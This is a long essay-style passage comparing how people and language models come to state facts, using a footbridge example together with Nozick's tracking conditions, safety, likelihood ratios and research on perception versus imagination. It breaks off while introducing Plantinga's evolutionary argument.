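# Do Human Minds Track Truth in a Way That Language Models Do Not?

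## What is being compared: how people and language models come to say that something is so

A language model is a computer program that produces text, and it learns to do so mostly from text that people wrote. People learn a great deal from text too, but they also see, handle and move around among the things they form beliefs about. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about how much this difference matters. The property in dispute is truth-tracking. A belief or statement tracks the truth when it depends on the fact, so that it would be different if the fact were different. The philosopher Robert Nozick gave this idea its best-known form in 1981, as a set of conditions on knowledge. A belief can be right without tracking the truth. For example, someone who assumes that every bridge is open will be right about most bridges on most days, but would still assume a bridge was open on the day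 it closed.

Suppose a council closes a footbridge from time to time for repairs. A year ago the local newspaper reported that the bridge had reopened. Today somebody wants to know whether it is open, and can ask a walker standing at the bridge, a reader who saw the report when it came out and has not visited the bridge since, a language model whose training text included the report, or a second model that can look up the council's live feed of closures.

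### How a person comes to believe something

A belief is the state of taking something to be so. People can hold beliefs without putting them into words, and their actions can reveal their beliefs, as their speech can. For example, a walker who believes the bridge is shut takes the road instead. People can also say things they do not believe. Anyone can inspect a language model's statements, but researchers dispute whether anything behind them counts as belief. "Statement" is therefore the safer word when comparing people with language models.

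The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists five sources that can turn a true belief into knowledge: perception, introspection, memory, reason and testimony. It does not count beliefs that arise from desire, prejudice or emotional need as knowledge, even when they happen to be true. Introspection, a person's access to her own mind, has little to do with bridges, but the other four sources are all relevant to the case.

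The walker relies on perception. Light from a barrier reaches her eyes, the bridge looks closed to her, and she believes that it is, usually without noticing any reasoning. The encyclopedia distinguishes two things that people treat as the same in everyday speech. She can see that the bridge is closed only if it is closed, but it can look closed to her when it is open, since the "barrier" may be a parked handcart. She can check by going closer, pushing at the barrier or trying the gate, and each attempt may produce a result that contradicts what she believed a moment earlier. The encyclopedia's list does not include action, but Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, includes intervention and practical failure, along with perception, testimony and measurement, among the routes that help people get things right.

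Memory keeps what the other sources supplied. Like perception, it can fail, as when a person seems to remember something that never happened. An accurate memory can also be out of date. The reader may recall the newspaper report word for word, but the report describes the bridge as it was last year.

Reason, in the encyclopedia's strict sense, covers what a person can know without relying on experience, such as that 12 divided by 3 is 4. Most everyday inference combines reason with the other sources. For example, a walker who sees a diversion sign and knows that the path leads only to the bridge can infer, before seeing the bridge, that it is closed.

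Testimony means learning something from what others say or write, whether in conversation, blog posts, newspaper articles, broadcasts or books. People have no separate faculty for it. They take it in through their eyes and ears and rely on someone else having got the matter right. Philosophers find this puzzling because a listener often has no idea how reliable the speaker is. Thomas Reid, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, suggested that people naturally accept what others tell them unless they have a special reason not to, but this doesn't show that the habit is reasonable. People's past experience with testimony may not justify it either, because they have checked so little of what they accept. Testimony matters for the comparison with language models because much of what an ordinary person could say about history, medicine or foreign cities came from it.

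### How a language model comes to state something

A language model is a neural network: layers of simple units, joined by numerical weights, that together turn an input into an output. Text enters as tokens, chunks that may be whole words or parts of words. Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens To Agents*, puts a typical vocabulary at 50,000 to 200,000 of them. For each position in a text, the network computes how probable every token in the vocabulary is, given the tokens so far:

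P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, give the example of "To be or not to", after which a model might assign the highest probability to "be". During training, software compares the model's probabilities with the token that comes next in the source text, then adjusts the weights slightly so that this token would have received a higher probability. It repeats this step across trillions of tokens from web pages, books, articles and computer code. Nobody has to label anything, because the text supplies the correct answer. "Correct" here means only that the writer used that token, so the model is trained to predict false sentences in the same way as true ones.

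To generate an answer, the software picks a token according to the probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. It repeats this until it picks a token that marks the end. Most systems pick with some randomness, so the same question can get different answers on different runs. The weights don't change during this process. The model also has a knowledge cutoff, the date when its developers stopped collecting training text. Barolo's example is GPT-5, which OpenAI released on August 7, 2025, about ten months after its cutoff of September 30, 2024.

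A network with only this training is a base model. It continues text, and it does not reliably answer questions: a question may draw a second question, because on the web questions often come in lists. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, distinguishes three methods by what each one teaches:

- Supervised fine-tuning teaches form. The network trains on example requests paired with good responses.
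- Preference tuning teaches taste. People rank alternative responses, a second network usually learns to predict their rankings, and training shifts the model towards responses that score well.
- Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards teaches judgment, in Verma's word for it. A program does the scoring, for instance by running a test on code that the model wrote or by comparing a final answer with the known one.

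As Reynolds points out, a rater's approval and an independently specified criterion are different targets, and "post-training" is a label for training towards either.

Researchers can study these stages separately. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 16 billion weights whose developers released a copy from every major stage, from pretraining (the next-token stage) through fine-tuning and preference tuning to reinforcement learning. Anyone can ask the base model and the finished assistant the same question about a footbridge and compare the answers.

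We cannot tell what a language model can do from its training objective alone. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that a model only predicts the next word and so cannot do anything that deserves a grander description. This inference overlooks post-training and treats the training objective as a complete account of what the system does. The objective does not show that a network has any impressive ability either. For most such questions, Millière and Buckner refer the reader to experiments on trained models.

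Developers can also connect a model to sources outside its weights. Barolo uses the question "What's the weather today in Vienna?" From its training alone, a model can produce a plausible invention or, after suitable post-training, a statement that it cannot help. With a weather tool, the model first outputs a structured request naming the tool and the city. The surrounding software runs the request and adds the returned data to the text the model is continuing, so the tokens that follow can depend on today's weather. Search works in the same way, with documents in place of weather data. Reynolds lists three ways search can fail: the index is out of date, a document is split in the wrong place so that the model receives only half the record, or a passage matches the wording of the question but is about something else.

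Some models take images, sound or sensor readings as well as text. A model trained on thousands of captioned photographs of bridges still has no picture of a particular bridge as it is today until a camera supplies one. Software can similarly add memory by saving notes from one conversation and loading them into a later one, without changing the model's weights.

### Which person, and which model?

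"Humans" and "language models" are both too broad to compare. Reynolds assesses what he calls an arrangement, which is a model together with any prompts, records, tools, sensors, checkers or human reviewers in use for the task. The human side needs to be equally specific, because a person standing at a bridge, a person in an armchair and a scientific community have very different resources.

| Who or what answers | What shaped it beforehand | What can reach it while it answers |
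|---|---|---|
| Base model | Next-token training on text up to the cutoff | The prompt |
| Chat model | The same, plus post-training | The prompt and the conversation so far |
| Model with search and tools | The same, often with practice in calling tools | Documents, database entries, results of running programs |
| Model with a camera or other sensors | Usually images and captions as well as text | Current images or readings |
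| One person looking | A lifetime of perception, action and testimony | The scene, and the results of acting on it |
| One person recalling something they read | The same lifetime, including the text in question | Memory, and whatever jogs it |
| A scientific community | Records, instruments, training, past corrections | New measurements, repeated experiments, criticism from colleagues |

The choice of what to compare can largely determine the result. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc, 2025) compares human judgment with model output in seven stages. The first pairs sensory and social information with a text prompt, and the last pairs value-sensitive judgment with probabilistic prediction. The human stages take place in a loop where "the world, other agents, and institutions continually push back", while the model stages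 describe a text-generating network on its own. The paper therefore compares a person plus a society with roughly a chat model without tools.

They draw the line there because, in their view, search and tools make the answers look more reliable without giving the system the machinery that normally makes reliability possible. *Beyond Epistemia* (2026) accepts their warning but rejects the comparison. It argues that matching the stages one by one assumes that the two processes occupy the same kind of place in comparable architectures.

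It is just as easy to credit a model with too much. If a model gets credit for every scientist who might someday check its output, then every model has the resources of human science, and so does anyone with access to a library. Reynolds prevents this by drawing a causal boundary that excludes from the arrangement any information that cannot affect the answer. A reviewer is therefore part of the arrangement only if they can still block or change the answer, which rules out someone who will first see it next year, too late to affect its use.

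The footbridge shows how much hangs on the pairing. Suppose that workers closed it at eight this morning.

- The walker sees the barrier and believes that the bridge is closed.
- The reader, at home, remembers the newspaper report and says that the bridge is open, perhaps adding that the news is a year old.
- The model without a feed assigns probabilities to "open" and "closed" that reflect the newspaper report and whatever else its training text contained about bridges. This morning's closure has had no effect on them.
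- The model with the feed outputs a request, receives the council's entry for today (if a clerk has made one) and can answer "closed".

The human advantage looks enormous when the walker is compared with the model without a feed, but the model with the feed does better than the reader. The fairest match for the model without a feed is probably the reader, because both depend on the same old report and have had no news since. They still differ in that the reader can go and look, while the model stays as it is until somebody connects it to a source of current information. The walker and the model with the feed are also a reasonable pair, although the model relies on a clerk's entry, which is testimony, and the walker relies only on what she sees.

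### Degree or kind

Researchers disagree about whether such differences are of degree or of kind. On the degree view, people may have more or better channels to the facts, and a model that gained them would close the gap. On the kind view, no increase in amount or accuracy would remove the difference. Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue that larger models refine their probability estimates without coming any closer to forming beliefs about the world. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), by contrast, treats cognitive capacity as a continuum, unevenly spread even among people, so a model's failure on some task does not prove that it lacks the capacity altogether. The philosopher Chandra Sripada likewise argues on the podcast Mindscape (2026) that the cognition of language models is more human-like than people suppose.

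## Choose a test: what it means for a belief to track the truth

Deciding whether people and language models differ in degree or in kind requires first saying what they might differ in. Philosophers have proposed several exact conditions for a belief to be properly connected to a fact, intending them as parts of a definition of knowledge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001), no such definition has won wide acceptance. People and machines can be compared without one, using a condition that applies in the same way to a walker, a newspaper reader and a language model, and that distinguishes depending on a fact from happening to be right about it.

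A true belief held for good reasons may still have no connection to the fact that makes it true. The encyclopedia gives an example from the Indian philosopher Dharmottara, who wrote around 770 CE. A traveller looking for water on a hot day sees a mirage, walks to the spot and finds water there under a rock. His belief was true and he had a reason for it, but the water did not cause him to believe it. Edmund Gettier published similar cases in 1963, and most philosophers have since accepted that justified true belief can fall short of knowledge.

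### Reliable processes

Alvin Goldman proposed in 1979 that whether a belief is justified depends on the reliability of the process that caused it (quoted in Hila 2024, *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*). He began with processes that people ordinarily trust, such as perception and memory, and noticed that they produce mostly true beliefs. Reliability is "the tendency of a process to produce beliefs that are true rather than false". The believer need not know that the process is reliable or be able to give any reasons. This view, known as reliabilism, seems convenient for judging machines because an evaluator can count correct answers.

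But answers can be mostly correct without depending on the facts. If the footbridge is open on 98 days out of 100, the person who assumes that every bridge is open is right about it 98% of the time. A walker who checks the bridge but misjudges what she sees on one day in 20 is right 95% of the time. Her score is lower, even though only her answer is likely to change when the bridge closes.

Goldman's formula also faces the generality problem, because the process that produces a belief can be described in many ways. The walker formed hers by sight, by sight at forty metres, and by sight at forty metres in fog. These processes have different success rates, and the formula doesn't specify which one to use. If the description is so narrow that it fits only this one belief, the process is either 100% or 0% reliable. The same problem arises for language models. "Answering questions", "answering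 questions about footbridges" and "answering this prompt at these settings" can all describe how a model produced the same output, and a developer who reports 90% accuracy has already chosen one such description.

### Nozick's conditions

Nozick replaced the success rate with two claims about what would happen if things were otherwise. In the abridged text of his 1981 account, Nozick (1988), in *Knowledge and Scepticism*, sets out four conditions for a person S to know that p:

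1. p is true.
2. S believes that p.
3. If p were not true, S would not believe that p.
4. If p were true, S would believe that p.

Philosophers call the third condition sensitivity and the fourth adherence. Nozick says a true belief that meets both tracks the truth. He does not separately require the belief to be justified.

One way to read the "if" in Nozick's third condition is to consider the possible worlds closest to ours in which p is false, and check whether S still believes p there. Nozick uses this reading without committing himself to it. The condition does not require S to avoid error in every conceivable situation. In a well-known example he discusses, Henry drives through the countryside, sees a barn and believes that it is one. If the district is full of papier-mâché copies, the object might have been a copy had it not been a barn, and Henry would still have believed it was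 a barn. So he does not know that it is a barn, although he is looking at a real one. If the copies are all in another country, they do not affect whether he knows. By the same reasoning, if a prankster had put fake barriers on open bridges around the district, the walker might not know that her own bridge was closed, even on a day when it really was.

The fourth condition rules out a case that the third allows. A man floats in a tank while its operators stimulate his brain to make him believe that he is in a tank. The belief is true, and his being in the tank is part of its cause. It is also sensitive, since he would not have it if he were not in the tank. But the operators could just as well have given him the opposite belief, so he might be in the tank and not believe it. Similarly, developers could train a model to repeat one sentence of their choosing. The sentence might be true, but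 they could just as well have trained the model to repeat a false one.

*Is Knowledge Safe?* (Baumann 2008) quotes a difficulty that Nozick found in his own account. A grandmother sees that her grandson is well when he visits. If he were ill or dead, the family would tell her he was well to spare her distress. She would therefore believe he was well even if he were not, yet she surely knows he is well when she sees him. Nozick therefore added the method to both conditions. The third becomes: if p were not true, and S used method M to settle whether p, S would not believe p by way of M. The grandmother meets this condition if her method is looking at her grandson, but not if it is listening to her relatives. The repair works, but it brings back the generality problem because it requires deciding what counts as the same method.

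The philosopher Ernest Sosa gives another counterexample. A resident of a tall block drops a bag of rubbish down the chute and believes that it will soon be in the basement. Most people would say she knows this. But her belief is not sensitive, because if the bag snagged on the way down, which almost never happens, she would still believe it had arrived.

Sosa's case is strong evidence against requiring sensitivity for knowledge. It is weaker evidence against using sensitivity to describe what a belief depends on, because the resident's belief does not depend on what happens to this bag. It depends on how the chute usually behaves, since she would have learnt to expect snags if bags had snagged every week. Similarly, if a model answers "open" because its training text mostly describes open bridges, its answer may depend on what bridges are usually like but not on the state of this bridge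 today.

### Safety

In 1999, Sosa proposed reversing Nozick's third condition. Zalabardo (2017), in *Safety, sensitivity and differential support*, states the resulting condition: S's belief that p is safe if, were S to believe p, p would be true. The two conditions differ because, with conditionals of this kind, "if not-p, then not-q" can be true while "if q, then p" is false. Timothy Williamson and Duncan Pritchard have also defended versions of safety.

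Sosa's condition requires p to be true in every world within some fixed distance of ours in which S believes p. If it covered only the closest world in which S believes p, every true belief would count as safe, because when S does believe p, that world is the actual one. The belief about the rubbish is safe if snags are rare enough that the worlds where they happen lie beyond the fixed distance.

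Zalabardo gives an example of a belief that is sensitive but not safe. Someone is looking at a vase on a stand in a room at 18°C. Hidden equipment will project a perfect hologram of the vase if the vase is missing and the room is at 19°C or above. If the vase were missing, the room would still be at 18°C and no hologram would appear, so the belief that the vase is there is sensitive. But the room could easily have been a degree warmer, and the viewer would then have believed the vase was there even if it was missing, so the belief is not safe. Zalabardo finds that intuitions conflict about whether the viewer knows the vase is there. He also thinks the example depends on applying a looser standard to sensitivity than to safety. If both have to hold across a margin of nearby worlds, every sensitive belief is also safe.

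Baumann describes a case in which safety looks too strict. Two bank robbers, Gottit and Nogood, each wear a perfect mask of the other's face. Frank sees a robber leave the bank and takes him for Nogood, until the mask slips and Frank sees that the robber is Gottit. Frank seems to know who it is. But on another day he could easily have seen Nogood in his Gottit mask and wrongly believed that he was Gottit, so the belief isn't safe. A defender of safety could reply that watching a mask slip is a different method from looking at a face. Baumann answers that if methods are defined by how things appear to Frank, Frank uses the same method both times. If methods also include facts that Frank cannot detect, it is hard to tell them apart without relying on whether the belief was true.

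Safety is too lenient in another way, which matters more for machines. Zalabardo considers the belief that MI6, the British intelligence service, does not keep a secret collection of living brains in vats. An official with the right clearance could know this, but someone who merely assumed it would also have a safe belief, because any world in which it is false is very remote. When a fact could not easily have been different, a belief in it is safe however it was formed. If printing counted as believing, a program that could print only "water contains hydrogen" would pass too, but only because that fact is stable.

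Sosa (2005) later refined this idea in a way that describes stored information well: a belief can be unsafe outright but safe relative to some further fact. The reader who relies on last year's newspaper could easily be wrong about the bridge, but could not easily be wrong if its status has not changed since the report. The same is true of a model trained on that report. Neither can confirm from the report that the status has not changed.

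### The footbridge in numbers

Sherrilyn Roush restated tracking in terms of conditional probabilities in 2005. Instead of considering which worlds are closest, she considers how probable the belief is when p is true and how probable it is when p is false. Tracking requires the first to be high and the second to be low. Dividing one by the other gives the likelihood ratio, which Roush uses in her account of evidence:

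likelihood ratio = P(answer "closed" | bridge closed) ÷ P(answer "closed" | bridge open)

A ratio of 1 means the answer is equally likely whether the bridge is open or closed, so it carries no information about the bridge. The further the ratio rises above 1, the more the answer should raise a listener's confidence that the bridge is closed.

The figures below are invented for illustration. Suppose the walker at the bridge says "closed" with probability 0.95 when it is closed and 0.05 when it is open. Her ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.05 = 19.

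The reader at home repeats an accurate report from a year ago. Assume that the bridge is equally likely to be open or closed at any time, and that its status today differs from its status in the report with probability 0.3. If the bridge is closed today, the reader answers "closed" with probability 0.7. If it is open today, the reader answers "closed" with probability 0.3. The ratio is 0.7 ÷ 0.3, or about 2.3. By symmetry, it is the same for the answer "open", which is the answer the report supports in the footbridge story.

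A language model that learnt the report and repeats it faithfully also has a ratio of 2.3, because the calculation is the same whether the report is stored in a brain or in numerical weights. If either of them gives the opposite of the report's answer one time in ten, the probabilities become 0.66 and 0.34, and the ratio falls to about 1.9.

| Who or what answers | P("closed") if closed | P("closed") if open | Ratio |
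|---|---|---|---|
| Walker at the bridge | 0.95 | 0.05 | 19 |
| Reader or model, report one year old | 0.70 | 0.30 | 2.3 |
| Reader or model, report two years old | 0.58 | 0.42 | 1.4 |
| Reader or model, flip probability 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Model with the council's feed | 0.90 | 0.02 | 45 |

The two-year figure assumes the same 0.3 chance of a change in each year. The status then matches the report if it changed in both years or in neither, and the probability of that is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. If the chance of a change is 0.5, the report is no better than a coin toss, so it doesn't track the status.

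In the last row, a hypothetical clerk records 90% of closures on the day and wrongly lists the bridge as closed on 2% of open days. A "closed" from this model is better evidence than a "closed" from the walker, even though it rests on testimony. Its "open" is weaker evidence than the walker's because the clerk misses 10% of closures. The ratio is 0.98 ÷ 0.10, or 9.8, compared with 19 for the walker.

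More text from the same date would not help the reader or the model without a feed, because the uncertainty comes from what happened afterwards. A thousand accurate reports from a year ago would leave the ratio at 2.3, while one accurate report from yesterday would raise it.

A high ratio doesn't by itself make an answer probably true, because that also depends on how often the bridge is closed. If it is closed on only 2 days in 100, the walker is right only about 28% of the time when she says "closed". Most of her "closed" answers are mistakes made on open days, because open days are far more common. Her answer still provides information, because it raises the probability that the bridge is closed from 2% to about 28%.

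### Which test to use

The probabilistic version best suits a comparison between people and machines. An evaluator can estimate it by holding the method fixed, collecting cases in which the fact differs, and recording whether the answers differ too. It also allows for degrees. Neither the reader nor the model meets Nozick's third condition about the bridge today, because last year's report would still exist if workers had closed the bridge this morning. They would also fail the condition with a report from last week or one from the last century, but the ratio distinguishes between those two reports.

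The evaluator also doesn't have to decide first whether a model has beliefs. The encyclopedia describes a case from Colin Radford in which Albert, taking a history quiz, says that Queen Elizabeth died in 1603. Albert thinks he is guessing, but he gets most of the answers right because he once learnt them. Radford concluded that Albert knows the date without believing it. Other philosophers argue either that he does believe it or that he doesn't know it, but the ratio for his answers is the same on all three views.

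The generality problem remains, since the walker's ratio in fog differs from her ratio in sunshine, but an evaluator can state the method and the conditions and use equally specific descriptions for the person and the machine. Mathematics needs separate treatment because there is no possible situation in which 12 divided by 3 is not 4, so nobody can check what a person or a model would say in one. An evaluator can instead set many different divisions and see whether the answers change as they should.

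The rubbish chute also counts against this version as a definition of knowledge. The resident would make the same prediction whether or not the bag was going to snag, so her ratio is close to 1. That is the correct result if the ratio is meant to measure dependence.

Tracking is therefore a relation between a particular method and a particular fact at a particular time, not a general trait of people or models. The reader's memory tracks very well whether the bridge was open a year ago, but rather poorly whether it is open now. The walker's eyesight tracks the barrier in front of her but gives her no information about a bridge ten miles away.

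### How text carries a fact

A belief based on a text can track the truth because different facts would have produced a different text. *Knowledge as Fact-Tracking True Belief* develops an account in which a true belief counts as knowledge only if it rests on reasons that would not exist if the belief were false. The reader's reason here is the newspaper report. A competent newspaper would not have announced the reopening if the bridge had stayed shut, so the report is a good reason to believe that the bridge was open last year, but a much weaker reason to believe that it is open this morning.

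With a language model the chain is longer. The state of the bridge affected what the reporter wrote, and the report affected the model's weights and so its later answer. The chain can break if the reporter invents the story, the developers filter the page out, or the model mixes up two bridges. If it holds, the answer depends on the fact even though the model never had contact with the bridge. This inherited tracking differs from live correction, which needs a way to get current information about the bridge.

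Nozick discusses a case from Gilbert Harman that shows how the chain can fail even when a text is true. A dictator dies, and the first editions of the newspapers report it. Every newspaper and broadcaster then falsely denies the story. One man misses the denials and goes on believing the dictator is dead. Nozick thinks the man does not know this. His belief fails the adherence condition because he would have believed the denials if he had come across them, as everyone else did.

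Training data drawn from that country's press would include both the first editions and the denials, probably with far more denials. If the press would have insisted that the dictator was alive whether or not he was, the denials carry no information about his death, however many there are. An evaluator who wants to know what a model learned from such texts therefore has to consider both whether they are accurate and what they would have contained if the facts had been different.

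### What researchers have asked of models

Computer scientists have often used a much simpler standard, crediting a model with knowing a fact if it correctly completes a sentence such as "The capital of Germany is". In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) compared this practice with five definitions of knowledge from philosophy. They then asked 105 people, about half of them philosophers and just over a third computer scientists, how far they agreed with each definition.

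| Knowledge is… | For a model, this means… | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| True belief | High confidence in p and whatever follows from it, and in nothing that contradicts it | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
| Justified true belief | High confidence in p, plus a rationale | 47% agreed | 57% agreed |
| A basic state that nothing simpler defines | p is in the model's store of knowledge | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |
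| Belief reached through intellectual virtue | Only an aim at truth leads the model to p | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
| Belief that supports correct predictions | p and relevant consequences are probably true and believed | 60% disagreed | 36% disagreed, 31% agreed |

Fierro and colleagues attribute the second definition, justified true belief, to Nozick. They also describe Gettier's paper as a challenge to Nozick's definition, although Gettier published it 18 years before Nozick's book. But Nozick argues against justified true belief in that book, using one of Gettier's cases. Two people are in his office, and he has good evidence that the first owns a Ford. That person doesn't, but the second, a stranger, does. Nozick's belief that somebody in the office owns a Ford is justified and true, but he would have held it even if nobody there did. He replaces justification with tracking, which is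 not among the five definitions, so the survey gives no evidence about whether either profession would accept tracking as a standard for models.

Philosophers and computer scientists surveyed in 2024 disagreed about whether language models know things now. Among the philosophers, 54% said no and 11% said yes, while 31% of the computer scientists said no and 34% said yes. More people in both groups thought that models could know things in principle (24% of the philosophers and 55% of the computer scientists).

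Fierro and colleagues also tried the definitions on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from that year. It answered that platypuses are mammals, that they have fur and that they lay eggs. But it also answered that mammals do not lay eggs, which would mean platypuses are not mammals, so it failed the strict true-belief definition. It passed the justification test because it could explain step by step why platypuses count as mammals, and the prediction test because "mammals do not lay eggs" is right in most cases. Many people would probably give the same four answers. The strict test measures whether answers are consistent with each other, not whether they depend on the facts, and someone using a ten-year-old atlas can give consistent answers about borders that have since moved.

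Hila argues that models increasingly meet Goldman's standard, since they reliably pass on information that people have already established. But unlike people, they lack reflective knowledge, which requires access to the reasons that make a belief well founded and an awareness of how reliable one's way of forming beliefs is. Hila adds that models have no access to ground truth, the facts against which one could check an answer. People select the data, and the models cannot weigh evidence for themselves, so they will reproduce whatever errors the data contain.

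Much of this also applies to people, as Hila accepts. Commuters cross a bridge without being able to justify the engineering standards behind it, and most students take their textbooks on trust. Hila answers that somebody in the community understands the reasons, and that each person has a duty to apply the higher standard in their own field. On this account, some people have reflective knowledge on some subjects, and the person recalling a newspaper report about a footbridge may have no more of it than the model does. The claim that models only transmit also fits base models better than models trained against automatically checked results, because such a check can reward a correct answer that nobody had written down.

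Reflection doesn't raise the ratio for a year-old report, which stays at 2.3 however well the reader understands journalism. It can help the reader see that 2.3 is low and choose a better method, such as walking to the bridge to look. That only helps if looking is a better method. Hila assumes it is, counting perception, attention and memory among the evolved processes that reliably track the truth and make reflective knowledge possible.

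## Test the human side first: does perception give people the truth?

The walker at the footbridge has a likelihood ratio of 19 only if she sees correctly 95% of the time. Vision scientists mostly describe seeing as a kind of guessing, in which the brain works out what probably caused the light that reached the eye. The philosopher Alvin Plantinga and the cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman have each argued that natural selection would not have made those guesses true.

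### Perception as inference

The image on the retina is flat, and many different scenes could have produced it. For example, a barrier one metre high at a distance of ten metres casts an image as tall as that of a two-metre barrier at twenty metres. In the 1860s the German physicist and physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz proposed that the brain works out which scene is present by unconscious inference. It draws on past experience much as a person reasons from evidence, but without the person noticing.

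Prakash, Stephens and colleagues, in *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, describe the modern version of this idea before attacking it. The visual system compares possible scenes by Bayes' rule:

P(scene | image) ∝ P(image | scene) × P(scene)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The first term on the right, the likelihood, is how probable the image would be if that scene were there. The second, the prior, is how probable the scene was before the image arrived. When several scenes fit the image equally well, the prior decides between them. For instance, people seem to assume that light comes from above, so a disc that is brighter in its upper half looks like a bump, and the same picture turned upside down looks like a dent.

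Predictive processing is a more recent theory of how the brain might carry out this inference. According to the theory, the brain constantly predicts incoming sensory signals, compares its predictions with what arrives, and uses the difference (the prediction error) to revise its estimate of what is out there. The neuroscientist Karl Friston developed much of the mathematics, and the philosophers Andy Clark and Jakob Hohwy worked out its implications for the mind. The neuroscientist Anil Seth calls perception a "controlled hallucination", meaning that the brain generates the experience and uses sensory signals to keep it consistent with the world. Researchers still dispute whether neurons really work this way, but the arithmetic applies to any system that combines an expectation with a measurement.

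Suppose the walker expects the barrier to be 10 metres ahead. Her expectation has a variance of 4, so it is typically off by about 2 metres (the square root of the variance). On a clear day her eyes indicate 14 metres, with a variance of 1. If the errors follow the usual bell curve, the best estimate weights each figure by its precision, which is 1 divided by its variance:

(10 × 1/4 + 14 × 1) ÷ (1/4 + 1) = 16.5 ÷ 1.25 = 13.2 metres

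In fog, her eyes again indicate 14 metres, but with a variance of 16:

(10 × 1/4 + 14 × 1/16) ÷ (1/4 + 1/16) = 3.375 ÷ 0.3125 = 10.8 metres

The prediction error is 4 metres in both cases, but she corrects her estimate by 80% of the error on the clear day and by 20% in fog. These percentages measure how much her estimate depends on the barrier's actual distance. If the barrier had stood one metre further away, her estimate would have been 0.8 metres longer on average in clear air, but only 0.2 metres longer in fog, where it mostly reflects what she expected.

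Looking again helps, because sixteen independent readings in fog that average 14 metres carry as much weight as one clear reading and bring her estimate back to 13.2. They don't help if fog makes every barrier look further away than it is, because all the readings then share the same error. A clear view also does little for someone whose expectation is much too firm. With a prior variance of 0.01, seeing the barrier at 14 metres moves the estimate only from 10 to 10.04.

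If this theory is right, brains predict too, so prediction alone doesn't separate a language model from a person. What corrects the predictions matters more. The walker can choose where to look, but she can't choose what light comes back from the bridge, and that light would have been different if workers had removed the barrier. Next-token training also corrects a network's predictions with input the network doesn't control, but that input is text, and the correction stops when training ends.

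### Telling seeing from imagining

A brain that generates its own experiences needs some way to tell them from those that come from outside. People can imagine a barrier that isn't there, and they would be in trouble if they regularly mistook it for a real one. Dijkstra, Fleming and Shea (2026), in *Why do we need imagination–reality monitoring?*, explain why imagination and perception are so easy to confuse. In their example, someone imagines turning a couch to see whether it will fit through the front door. The efficient way to do this is to run the imagined scene on the perceptual system itself, and brain recordings indicate that people do. A separate system for imagining would need a second copy of everything the brain has learnt about how objects look and move, which would be very wasteful. Copying only the image of the couch would not let the brain simulate turning it. Because imagination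 and perception share a system, the same brain activity can come from a real couch or an imaginary one.

In 1910, the psychologist Mary Cheves West Perky asked people to imagine objects on a wall while she secretly projected faint pictures of the same objects onto it. None of them noticed that the pictures were real. Her experiment is hard to repeat with the same person, because anyone who discovers one real picture starts looking for others. In *Subjective signal strength distinguishes reality from imagination*, Dijkstra and Fleming (2023) avoided this problem by recruiting hundreds of people online and testing each only once.

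Participants watched flickering noise on a screen while imagining a grating, a pattern of parallel stripes, tilted left or right. After each attempt they rated how vivid the image was from 1 to 5. On the tenth attempt, without warning, the software faded a real grating into the noise until it was barely detectable. For some participants the real grating had the tilt they were imagining, and for the rest it was at right angles to it. Participants then said whether there had been a grating on the screen or they had only imagined one.

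Dijkstra and Fleming worked out in advance what three theories predicted:

- If the brain keeps seeing and imagining apart, it should make no difference whether the tilts match.
- If the brain discounts whatever it is trying to imagine, as Perky's result suggests, people should call a matching grating real less often.
- If the brain adds the two signals together, people should call a matching grating real more often, and those who do so should also report more vivid imagery.

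The results fitted the adding theory. Among the 272 people in the final sample, 41% of those with a matching grating said it was real, compared with 25% of the others. In the matching group, average vividness was 3.12 among people who said the grating was real and 2.16 among those who thought they had imagined it.

In Dijkstra and Fleming's proposed model, the brain compares the combined signal from imagery and perception with a threshold, set at 2.5 in their simulations, and treats anything above it as real. If a faint real grating adds 1 to the signal and there is no random noise, someone whose imagery has a strength of 2 reaches 3 when the grating is there and 2 when it is not, and so gets both cases right. Someone whose imagery has a strength of 3 is over the threshold even when the screen is blank, and so treats an imagined grating as real.

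A second experiment tested that last case by never showing a grating. Of the 339 people in the final sample, 40 (about 12%) still reported one. These 40 reported more vivid imagery than the others did, both on that attempt (2.8 against 2.29) and on earlier ones.

Across the two experiments, people answered "there was a grating" 41% of the time when a matching grating was there and 12% of the time when there was none, which gives a rough likelihood ratio of about 3.5. This is not much better than the 2.3 for the reader with a year-old newspaper. But the conditions were extremely unfavourable, since the grating was barely visible and nobody had a reason to expect it. In ordinary daylight, real things produce much stronger signals than imagined ones, so Dijkstra and Fleming think such mistakes are rare in everyday life.

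The method fails when imagery becomes strong enough, and they suggest that some hallucinations arise this way. It can also fail when the threshold is in the wrong place. Perky's participants, who had probably never come across a hidden projector, may have needed unusually strong evidence to believe that a picture was real. Dijkstra, Mazor and Fleming (2024) found in *Confidence ratings do not distinguish imagination from reality* that people cannot rely on a feeling of certainty to catch these errors.

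In the eighteenth century, David Hume thought that vivid appearances seem real and faint ones imaginary. According to *Imagery*, vividness cannot be the only criterion, since people can vividly imagine impossible objects. Control is another cue, since people can summon and move images at will but cannot do this with a real barrier. It is imperfect too, because images sometimes come to mind involuntarily. Dijkstra, Fleming and Shea conclude that the brain has to weigh several imperfect cues. The walker can also check by going up to the barrier and pushing it, which the people watching a screen could not do.

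### Plantinga's argument from evolution

Those experiments show perception going wrong in conditions that researchers designed to be difficult. Plantinga's argument is about human faculties in general. Plantinga, in *Evolution versus Naturalism*, accepts that people's beliefs are mostly true, but thinks that someone who believes in evolution and not in God has no right to assume it. The argument depends on a conditional probability:

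P(R | N & E) is low, or nobody can tell what it is

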